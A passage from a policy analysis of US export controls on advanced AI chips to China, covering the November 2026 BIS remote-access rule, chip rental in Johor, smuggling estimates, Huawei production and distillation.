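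Europe is a useful comparison because being able to buy chips freely was not enough to give it a large share of the world's AI computing power. Most buyers there never needed a licence for H100s, and companies in ten EU countries, Norway and Britain would have kept nearly unlimited access under the diffusion rule. Yet Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe's share is only about 5 per cent, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025.

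Johor had advantages of its own. Singapore, across a narrow strait, stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when data centres were using 7 per cent of its electricity. Fortune (2025) reported that developers then moved to Malaysia for its cheap land, abundant energy and welcoming government. DayOne's *Johor, Malaysia Data Center* lists much the same advantages for customers, along with direct connections to Singapore. Short connections matter less for training, which can run far from a model's users, but they help a site earn money from other work.

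Demand in Malaysia also comes from outside China. *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to be an anchor customer at two planned Malaysian data centres run by the Australian company Firmus. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* noted in 2025 that Malaysia had been on track to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026, so the boom was already under way when BIS tried to cap it.

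These advantages explain why someone would build in Johor, but not why Chinese companies needed so many Nvidia chips outside China. They had data centres at home but could not lawfully fill them with the best hardware. Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that data centres had gone up elsewhere since the 2023 rules and that users could access them remotely. Export controls are the best explanation for why Chinese demand moved abroad, and they almost certainly explain why Chinese companies rented leading chips there instead of buying them.

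It is harder to tell whether the controls led companies to build in Johor. Work on Nusajaya's AI buildings began in June 2023, after BIS had banned A100s from China but before it extended licensing to Vietnam and the Gulf. From October 2023, most buyers in Malaysia needed no licence, unlike those in Vietnam and the Gulf, and Malaysia was also next to Singapore. Batam had both advantages too. Separating their effects requires a site near Singapore where chips needed a licence, and there was none until November 2026. Buyers without American headquarters now need a licence in Malaysia and Indonesia. If American tenants fill the space that Chinese companies leave, geography and electricity were probably more important than the lack of a licence requirement. If construction stops, the opposite is more likely.

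### What the unenforced rule leaves unknown

Nobody can say how much of this the diffusion rule would have changed, because its effects depended on decisions BIS never had to make. Malaysia's limit could have been anywhere from about 50,000 to about 900,000 H100s, depending on how many operators BIS approved, and the actual growth in Johor falls between these figures.

The limits would also have tightened faster than BIS intended. BIS meant approved national operators to stay about 12 months behind the frontier. But the largest single site already had about 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months. The cap for the end of 2026 was about 270,000, so an operator at its limit would have been at least 15 months behind the record, and further behind with newer chips. BIS could have raised the caps, but there is no way to know whether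 it would have.

Buyers would have adapted too. They might have moved projects to Japan or Norway, rented more computing power in the United States, or split orders between companies that looked unconnected. They could also have bought weaker hardware, since Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count against a country's cap. All of these would have changed where clusters were built, but only some would have reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers.

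The four months when companies expected to have to comply with the rule provide only a little evidence. The Wall Street Journal report in Mint says that shelving the rule let Chinese companies rent abroad, but Aolani had been leasing H100s to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, when the rule was still due to take effect. Nusajaya's third to sixth buildings were finished by January 2026. If they took as long as the first two, construction began around the middle of 2024, before BIS published the rule, and continued while it was pending. On the same assumption, the last four would have been started in early 2025. Their developer may have bet that the rule would not last, expected BIS to approve its customers, or kept to its schedule.

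## What did the November 2026 rule on rented computing power change?

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could not lawfully get H100s for its own data centre in Johor without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company nearby. BIS's remote access rule, formally "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", narrowed that gap. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know it provides more than a small cluster's worth of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS also began to require licences for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

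### Renting instead of buying

A company that rents chips connects to them over the internet, uploads its code and data, and downloads the weights of the finished model. The training run is much the same wherever the chips are. The renter depends on the owner, who can raise the price or end the contract. But by renting, ByteDance and its rivals could use chips that BIS would not let them own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the hardware.

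Trade figures fit this account. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but Chinese companies had less need for smuggled chips while renting computing power looked legal.

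### How much Chinese companies rented

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that remote access supplied more than a third of China's AI computing power. In November, using a new model, it put the share at roughly a fifth. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated 24 per cent for the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's lower figure probably reflects the new model or a larger count of chips inside China. It does not mean that Chinese companies were renting less, because the sites they rent in Johor and Batam kept growing between the two estimates.

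Rented chips make up more of the computing power that can train the most advanced models, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk puts the rented share of this capacity at a third, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. If nearly all rented chips are in large clusters, its figures imply these totals:

- Chinese computing power usable for frontier training: 1.2 million × 3 = 3.6 million H100 equivalents
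- all Chinese computing power: 1.2 million × 5 = 6 million
- capacity unsuitable for frontier training: about 2.4 million, or 40 per cent

ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative. The weakest part is probably the identity of the tenants, which operators rarely disclose.

Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories that the developers had used Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300. Chinese companies could only have rented or smuggled these chips, but the signs do not show which.

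Three sites in Johor have about 94 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites with probable Chinese tenants. Two are DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas centres, and the third belongs to Bridge Data Centres. Most of the rest is at Oracle's site on Batam. BIS could affect most of the known capacity by dealing with these three operators, but that might push tenants towards smaller sites that are harder to find.

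### What triggers the licence requirement

The rule created section 744.24 of the EAR. It works through the supply of chips that a landlord needs and does not ban rental contracts as such. A transaction needs a licence when all of these are true:

- Someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country an advanced chip, a computer containing one, or related software or technology.
- The item is for a data centre outside the United States.
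- The data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies that meet the headquarters test.
- The supplier has "knowledge" of this, in the EAR's broad sense.

The rule covers the weaker data-centre chips in class 3A090.b as well as the H100's class, but not separate high-bandwidth memory. No licence exceptions apply, and suppliers cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made server. BIS can also impose the licence requirement on a company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and will review them case by case. ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for that review.

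The threshold applies to the computing power that covered companies receive, regardless of the data centre's size. An operator with 100,000 chips could rent 500 H100s to a Shanghai company without a licence under this section. BIS appears to add up the computing power rented to all covered customers, so ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would take the operator over the threshold.

BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that work as a single system, sharing resources and workloads and copying data between them. The definition includes digital links, so the sites do not need a dedicated cable. An operator that manages three Johor buildings as one cloud has to count all three. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

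### A limit far below frontier training

An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed 12 million TPP. With newer hardware it takes 223 B300s, or four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The same assumptions as before give the time such a cluster would need for 10^26 operations:

- peak speed: 12 million ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17
- training speed at 35 per cent: 2.6 × 10^17 operations a second, or 2.3 × 10^22 a day
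- time to reach 10^26 operations: about 4,400 days, or 12 years

No developer would attempt a frontier training run on 758 H100s, so BIS must have had other reasons for choosing such a low number. One is that running trained models also takes chips. The BIS explanation of the rule covers "training or running" advanced models, and a cluster of that size could serve many users.

A low limit also makes it harder to divide a large cluster into lawful pieces. A Chinese developer that wanted 20,000 H100s without a licence would have to spread them over at least 27 data centres with 757 chips each. If it then networked the sites to train one model, BIS could treat them as linked and count their chips together.

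A company could stay below the threshold and still train a model comparable to DeepSeek's V3, which was among the best openly published models at the end of 2024. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 757 H100s could supply in about five months. That would leave no spare chips for the experiments that come before such a run.

BIS's earlier limits were looser. The diffusion rule would have let a buyer import more than twice the new threshold each year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts. The new threshold is equivalent to about 1.1 megawatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per H100, as in Nusajaya's first buildings.

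The drawback is that BIS will also have to handle rentals that have little to do with frontier AI. If a Chinese carmaker rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand to develop driving software, the data centre operator or its chip supplier now needs a licence. BIS's forecast of only a hundred applications suggests that it expects many operators to drop such customers.

### Customers and the companies behind them

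The headquarters test now applies to a data centre's customers. The licence requirement depends only on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, but BIS expects data centres to check ownership more broadly. For example, a Chinese fund's minority stake in a Singaporean start-up would not automatically make the start-up a covered company, but the data centre should find out about it.

The rule extends to computing power provided "to or for" a covered company, directly or indirectly. If a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners rents 5,000 H100s in Johor and trains a model on contract for a laboratory in Hangzhou, the arrangement exceeds the limit because the laboratory benefits from the chips, even if it never logs in. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises operators to check who ultimately benefits from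 the work, as well as who signed the contract.

The supplier sells to the data centre, which rents to the Singaporean company, which works for the Chinese laboratory. BIS's presumption of knowledge will catch data centres that refuse to answer the supplier's questions, but it is much less useful against a data centre that provides complete files about a customer who has lied.

### When the customers change

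An operator that buys chips for an Australian customer and rents them to a Chinese one a year later needs a licence, because BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. Whoever possesses the chips must get the licence, even a company that had no part in importing them. Anyone who ships chips without a licence must now tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will require one.

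Operators already serving Chinese companies at scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. According to WilmerHale, BIS has not defined "significant" computing power for this purpose, although it probably means the same 12 million TPP. Chips in transit on 19 November still fell under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

### Recommender systems

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which it defines narrowly as tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users. The definition excludes systems that generate new content. Suppliers must report their use of the exemption to BIS.

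The exemption matters a great deal in Johor because DayOne's main customer is probably ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of the work at DayOne's sites was for TikTok's recommendations, it would exempt a large part of the capacity that the rule seemed designed to restrict. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told ChinaTalk that a broad reading could make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

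"Exclusively" sets a strict condition that would be difficult to check, because the same GPUs can train a recommender one week and a language model the next. The company renting them out can see how much power they draw more easily than what they are computing. An inspector would need access to the customer's records or software, and BIS has not explained how it would get that access in a Malaysian data center holding a Chinese company's data.

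### Chips inside the United States

Section 744.24 covers only data centres abroad, so a Chinese company can still rent any amount of computing power in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this and wonders whether Chinese laboratories will start renting there on a large scale.

Oddly, the rule would have moved Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia to data centres in the United States. The US government could supervise them more easily there, because it can demand records from an American data centre operator without asking another country for help. But it never finalised the customer identity checks that it proposed for American cloud companies in January 2024, and Chinese customers could train the same models in Virginia as in Johor.

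### Licences for five countries

The licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the buyer plans to use the chips. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

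According to National Law Review, BIS will consider each application's effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how far it cooperates on enforcement. The November 2026 rule sets no numerical cap like Malaysia's allocation under the diffusion rule. BIS could approve 300,000 H100s for Johor or none, and a company planning a data centre cannot tell from the rule which is more likely.

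The requirement also lets BIS attach conditions to licences for Malaysia, which it could not do in 2024. It can ask a Malaysian operator about its tenants before the first server arrives, and require the operator to keep Chinese companies out.

Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement, but suppliers using the exemption have to report to BIS every month on the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exemption doesn't cover any other requirement, so an American cloud company could bring 50,000 chips into Johor without a licence but would need one before renting 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese customer. Server makers in the region can also keep using the manufacturing exception, which was carried over from the diffusion rule.

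BIS has warned governments as well as companies. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls.

### The older 50 per cent test

The 2023 headquarters test, in section 744.23, applies to chips "for an entity" based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS now argues that "for" includes some rentals. On its reading, a supplier needs a licence if one such company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning it takes more than half of the computing power.

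The two tests can give different answers. Suppose that a single Chinese company rents H100s in a data centre abroad:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP (section 744.24)? | Over half the capacity (section 744.23)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

The older test may also be harder to satisfy. BIS promises case-by-case review under the new section, but its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies' chips in third countries. If BIS applies that policy to majority tenants too, an operator with one dominant Chinese customer would be less likely to win approval than one that splits its capacity among several.

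Nvidia seems to have already been applying a similar standard. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, the company told data centre operators earlier in November that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers. An operator that just met this requirement could still be far over the new threshold.

### Does BIS have the authority?

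BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity is outside the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software. A company could let foreigners use a program on its American server, as long as they could not download it and received no controlled technology.

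Congress considered changing this by statute, and the House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists the bill's Senate sponsors as the Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The Senate has not passed the bill, which will lapse if the Senate still hasn't passed it when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

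BIS had supported the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed the extra power. The bill would also have gone further than the rule, since it was meant to cover some foreign access to chips inside the United States.

BIS can reasonably defend much of section 744.24, because it has long had the power to restrict exports by end use and to treat a change of end use abroad as a transfer. A rule against supplying chips for a certain kind of data centre has the same form as one against supplying them for a Chinese supercomputer. On this view, BIS still regulates the chips and affects the rental service only indirectly.

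The defence is weaker for operators that were already renting to Chinese companies. Their chips have arrived and their customers have not changed, so nobody is exporting, reexporting or transferring anything. BIS still requires them to get a licence by February. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. The stated penalty, "future export restrictions", would apply to chips they have not yet bought, and it may be the only penalty BIS can clearly impose on them.

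BIS's reading of the 2023 rule would help it here. If a supplier needed a licence in 2024 to send chips to a data centre with a majority Chinese tenant, the original shipment was a violation and BIS can act on it now. BIS has advised companies in that position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past rentals "contestable", and several pieces of evidence count against them:

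- The 2023 rule did not mention renting. Its example of a covered company, in the BIS text, is a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad, which would be the owner of the chips.
- When BIS issued that rule, it said it was still considering what to do about remote access.
- Guidance from BIS (2026) in May told bona fide data centre operators that they did not have to stop ongoing activity if they otherwise complied with the EAR.
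- BIS asked Congress for a law to deal with the problem.

The wording allows BIS's interpretation, since chips can be "for" a company that will use them without owning them. But few operators could have guessed that BIS read it this way. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (3 December 2026) still describes the earlier rules as having "arguably" left remote access open.

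A court may never settle the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether. A Malaysian operator also has little reason to sue the agency that decides whether it can buy more chips.

### The first weeks

In early November, before the rule appeared, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern. The lease would have been well over a hundred times the new threshold. The US government could evidently influence an American provider without a rule, but it might have had less influence over a Malaysian one.

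The rule also removed ways for chip factories to certify on their own that a customer's chips were not subject to export controls. TSMC and Samsung responded by pausing some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually, though BIS has become slower at processing licences in recent years.

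ChinaTalk suggests that Xi Jinping might not mind the restrictions on rented chips. This is plausible, because Chinese companies that lose access in Johor will need more of the domestic chips that Beijing wants them to buy. But Beijing also wanted these companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, and BIS has now made it harder for them to own or rent chips in South-East Asia.

### How many months of delay?

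ChinaTalk modelled the rule's effect as a delay. If the rule causes Chinese companies to reach a given amount of computing power in June instead of March, it has delayed them by three months. The model counts installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including those rented abroad.

The estimated delay depends most on what ChinaTalk calls effective reach, the share of China's rented computing power that the rule stops. Uncertainty about reach accounts for about half the spread in the results. Each additional 10 percentage points of reach adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. If that relationship holds over the whole range, stopping all the rentals would delay China by a little over ten months.

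Reach will be lower than 100 per cent because BIS will approve some licences and some customers will evade the rule. Suppose that the rule covers 95 per cent of rented capacity, that BIS licenses a fifth of this, and that a quarter of the remainder leaks to Chinese companies through intermediaries:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.57

If the rule's reach were 57 per cent, the delay would be about six months. The licensing and leakage figures here are only illustrative, and nobody yet has good evidence for either. According to ChinaTalk, the rule's wording covers nearly all visible rented capacity, but this depends on BIS reading the recommender exemption narrowly.

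The model omits two factors that would change its result. The new limits on chip factories should add to the delay, while renting in Virginia would reduce it, because a Chinese laboratory can also train on chips rented in the United States. The model also measures hardware, not what Chinese AI systems can do. Developers can narrow a gap in ability by training on a rival's outputs, a technique called distillation, or by stealing its model weights. They would still need chips to offer the resulting systems to millions of users, so a limit on hardware would affect them then too.

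Without the rule, the amount of rented computing power would probably have grown. The research firm SemiAnalysis had predicted that the largest Chinese technology companies would double their overseas leasing by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts.

### Who will enforce it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will use the rule vigorously. A week after it came out, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive. Huang had resigned during a scandal over diverted chips that also involved the Singapore company Megaspeed. Nvidia would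 lose sales if BIS enforced the rule strictly.

The rule is already in force, but companies can send BIS comments on it until 19 January 2027. The comments are likely to cover the threshold, the treatment of linked sites and the position of American data centres. Operators with large Chinese customers must have a licence by 17 February, so an application still pending then may not protect them.

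## How much training can escape limits on hardware?

Even if BIS stopped every rental, Chinese developers could still use smuggled chips, chips made in China and a growing set of techniques for training with less hardware. According to the Wall Street Journal report in Mint, the Institute for Progress estimates that smuggling supplies about 22 per cent of China's AI computing power in 2026, nearly as much as renting does. With all these options available, the best Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind the best American ones, although the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power.

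### Smuggled chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) tried to measure smuggling from both supply and sales. For supply, the researchers added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, discounted doubtful allegations and scaled up the total for undiscovered cases. For sales, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sells.

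The supply method gives about 530,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and the market method about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing power at the time. The table compares this combined estimate with two others, using Epoch AI's conversions.

| Estimate | Period | H100 equivalents smuggled | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
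| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.29 million |
| ChinaTalk | Total to the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Total to the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.59 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its market model from CNAS. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found between 10 and 80 per cent of it, with 25 per cent as its middle guess. At 25 per cent, four chips were smuggled for every one found, compared with 1.25 at 80 per cent.

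Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the documented allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a company that sent many of them on to China. The indictment traces $510 million of servers to China, and the case is ongoing. The other case concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 reached China.

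The Commerce and Justice departments have since confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to ChinaTalk. Press reports name Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur, as a Megaspeed supplier. ChinaTalk also cites a New York Times investigation that found Aivres had sent out more than $5 billion of American technology.

Estimates for 2026 are less certain because the Institute for Progress has to guess how many chips are arriving this year. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the institute put China's total at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, so a 22 per cent share would be about one million. In an earlier analysis, described in Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), the institute assumed that China would smuggle in 4 per cent of the chips that American companies planned to make.

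Smuggling weakens a limit on cluster size only if someone gathers the chips in one place. Epoch AI counts the chips in the Supermicro allegations as equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. In a single cluster, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 24 days at 35 per cent utilisation. But many sellers deal in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, China has built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but industry insiders consider them far too few to meet the demand for training.

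Prices also suggest that smugglers are not meeting demand. A B300 system that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China in the autumn of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Epoch AI had found resale prices of one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price in earlier cases. Such a large markup gives smugglers a strong reason to bring in more chips. The November rule could also add to the supply. Some people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new tenants.

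### Officers and location checks

BIS is sending more staff abroad in response. It had eight export control officers overseas in 2025, including one in Singapore who covered all of South-East Asia. Mint reports that the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress approves the money. Malaysia and Thailand will get their own officers. One officer's visit to a warehouse in December 2025 helped prosecutors build the case over the $510 million of servers.

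Even 65 officers could visit each site only occasionally, so some members of Congress want the hardware to report its location. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. In April 2026 it was still going through Congress, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Nvidia has gone part of the way without a law, and now requires South-East Asian cloud companies to use its tracking software if they want to become official partners.

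Location checks would help most against large diversions such as those alleged in the Supermicro case, because an inspector could go straight to a site whose chips had moved or stopped reporting. They would not reveal who was using chips that had stayed at their approved sites, and they probably could not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China.

### Chips made in China

Expansión reports that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. But DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times. If DeepSeek succeeds using mainly Huawei hardware, it will show that Chinese chips can support a large frontier training run.

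Huawei's site at Horinger has Ascend chips equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s. At 35 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks, or in three months if engineers got only half that performance from the chips. A run fifty times larger, at 5 × 10^27 operations, would take between five and a half and eleven and a half years. This suggests that Chinese chips can get around a fixed limit on cluster size, but Huawei cannot yet supply enough of them to keep up as frontier training runs grow.

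Estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 range from about 750,000 of its latest chip to 1.6 million chips, probably because the higher figure includes older models. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the share at 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027, even assuming that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In a Hudson Institute piece, David Feith cites a lower Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States.

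Huawei trails Nvidia in chip quality as well as quantity. Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and possibly 17 times by 2027. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire explains that Chinese factories are probably stuck at the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing, so Huawei cannot fit more transistors into the same area with each new design, as Nvidia does. Huawei compensates by linking very large numbers of chips. It has also brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by nine months to early 2027.

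Memory seems to be the tightest limit on production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make millions of Ascend processors, while SMIC's advanced lines could handle about 60,000 a month in 2026. But each processor also needs the high-bandwidth memory that BIS restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The forecast depends on how fast Chinese companies learn to make this memory, which is hard to judge from outside.

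### Chinese designs made abroad

Chinese companies can also design a chip and pay a foreign foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, to produce it. The chip controls cover this if the design exceeds the performance thresholds, but the foundry has to know that it does. BIS (2025) explained in January 2025 that foundries often could not tell, because a customer might misstate a chip's performance and the contract might bar the foundry from examining the design. A chip could also cross the threshold after it left the foundry, once another company had packaged it with memory.

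Until then, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It had since concluded that smaller chips could cross the threshold too. The January 2025 rule therefore presumed that certain chips made with advanced processes needed a licence, and gave foundries three main ways to overcome the presumption:

- BIS had approved the chip's designer.
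- The designer was "authorised", meaning that it was based in Taiwan or a partner country, had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country and had agreed to supply information for the foundry to report to BIS.
- A packaging company that BIS had approved handled the chip and could confirm its specifications.

This presumption worked through the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS stopped enforcing for most destinations four months later. BIS kept the approval system for chip designers, and its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave companies until 31 December 2026 to apply.

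The November 2026 rule gave the system its own legal basis. According to Holland & Knight, foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to send the chips anywhere unless the designer is approved or authorised. Designers in Israel cannot use the authorised route, so those without approval face immediate disruption. For Chinese designers, the important change is that foundries can no longer self-certify, which led TSMC and Samsung to pause some shipments.

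The effect could be large. Tom's Hardware reports that China will have a supply of up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, including about one million made overseas. If most of those come from foreign foundries working for Chinese designers, the rule threatens more than a quarter of the supply. Nobody outside the industry yet knows how many designers had used the old route or how many licences BIS will grant.

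### The falling cost of a given ability

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation, but the rate is disputed. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the computation needed to match an earlier model may fall as much as 60-fold in a year. A commenter thought that estimate too high and threefold too low, and considered 16- to 26-fold reasonable, though perhaps slightly high, for matching a benchmark score.

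The difference matters for the November rule's threshold. A cluster of 757 H100s, the largest that stays below it, would need about 4,400 days for a run of 10^26 operations. One year later, the same model would take that cluster:

- about four years, if the computation needed fell threefold
- about nine months, if it fell 16-fold
- about ten weeks, if it fell 60-fold

A fixed limit on cluster size therefore eventually stops preventing developers from reaching any particular capability, possibly within two years. This is serious if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability, such as help with weapons design, away from a government altogether. It matters less if the aim is to keep Chinese developers behind, because American laboratories can use most of the same improvements on much larger clusters.

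### Learning from a rival's model

Part of the fall in computation comes from distillation, which developers often use legitimately on their own models. CNAS (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" to mean extracting abilities from American systems, without permission, on behalf of a foreign adversary.

Training a small model on a stronger model's output can improve it greatly. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a study in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, raising its score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports stricter controls, so it has a reason to report a high number, but no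 outsider has the same records.

American developers have responded by hiding their models' detailed reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data attackers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to adapt. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that the measures are weaker for programming, because a customer has to see the code a model writes and the steps it takes, and can test whether the code works.

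Distillation, which chip rules do not address, can bring a model trained on a smaller cluster close to the best published model, so it undermines limits on cluster size more than ordinary efficiency gains do. It helps much less in surpassing that model, because the developer then has nothing better to copy.

### Splitting the work between sites

A developer that splits a training run between distant sites has to exchange partial results over links much slower than those inside a data center. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, occupies two terabytes. Sending it between two cities over a line carrying 100 gigabits a second would take 160 seconds, far too long to repeat after each training step. If each site trains its own copy of the model for a hundred steps before the sites combine their results, the average delay falls to 1.6 seconds a step. The copies diverge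 between exchanges, so the final model may be slightly worse or need more computation.

Training a model across several sites works at some scale. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and the start-up Prime Intellect trained a much smaller model in 2024 on machines on three continents. This directly gets around any rule that measures one building at a time, such as BIS's 2022 limit on supercomputers. The November 2026 rule counts linked data centres together, but BIS has to discover the link, and a dozen small sites attract less attention than one site drawing 400 megawatts.

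Splitting a run adds no computing power, however, so it helps only a developer that already has enough chips but in scattered places, as a buyer of smuggled hardware might.

### Reinforcement learning and everyday use

The shift towards reinforcement learning has also made cluster size less important. In this technique, a developer gives a model tasks such as mathematics problems, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts it towards whatever worked. American companies now spend more than half their computing resources on this and related techniques, compared with a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the pace of improvement nearly doubled from April 2024, about when the shift began.

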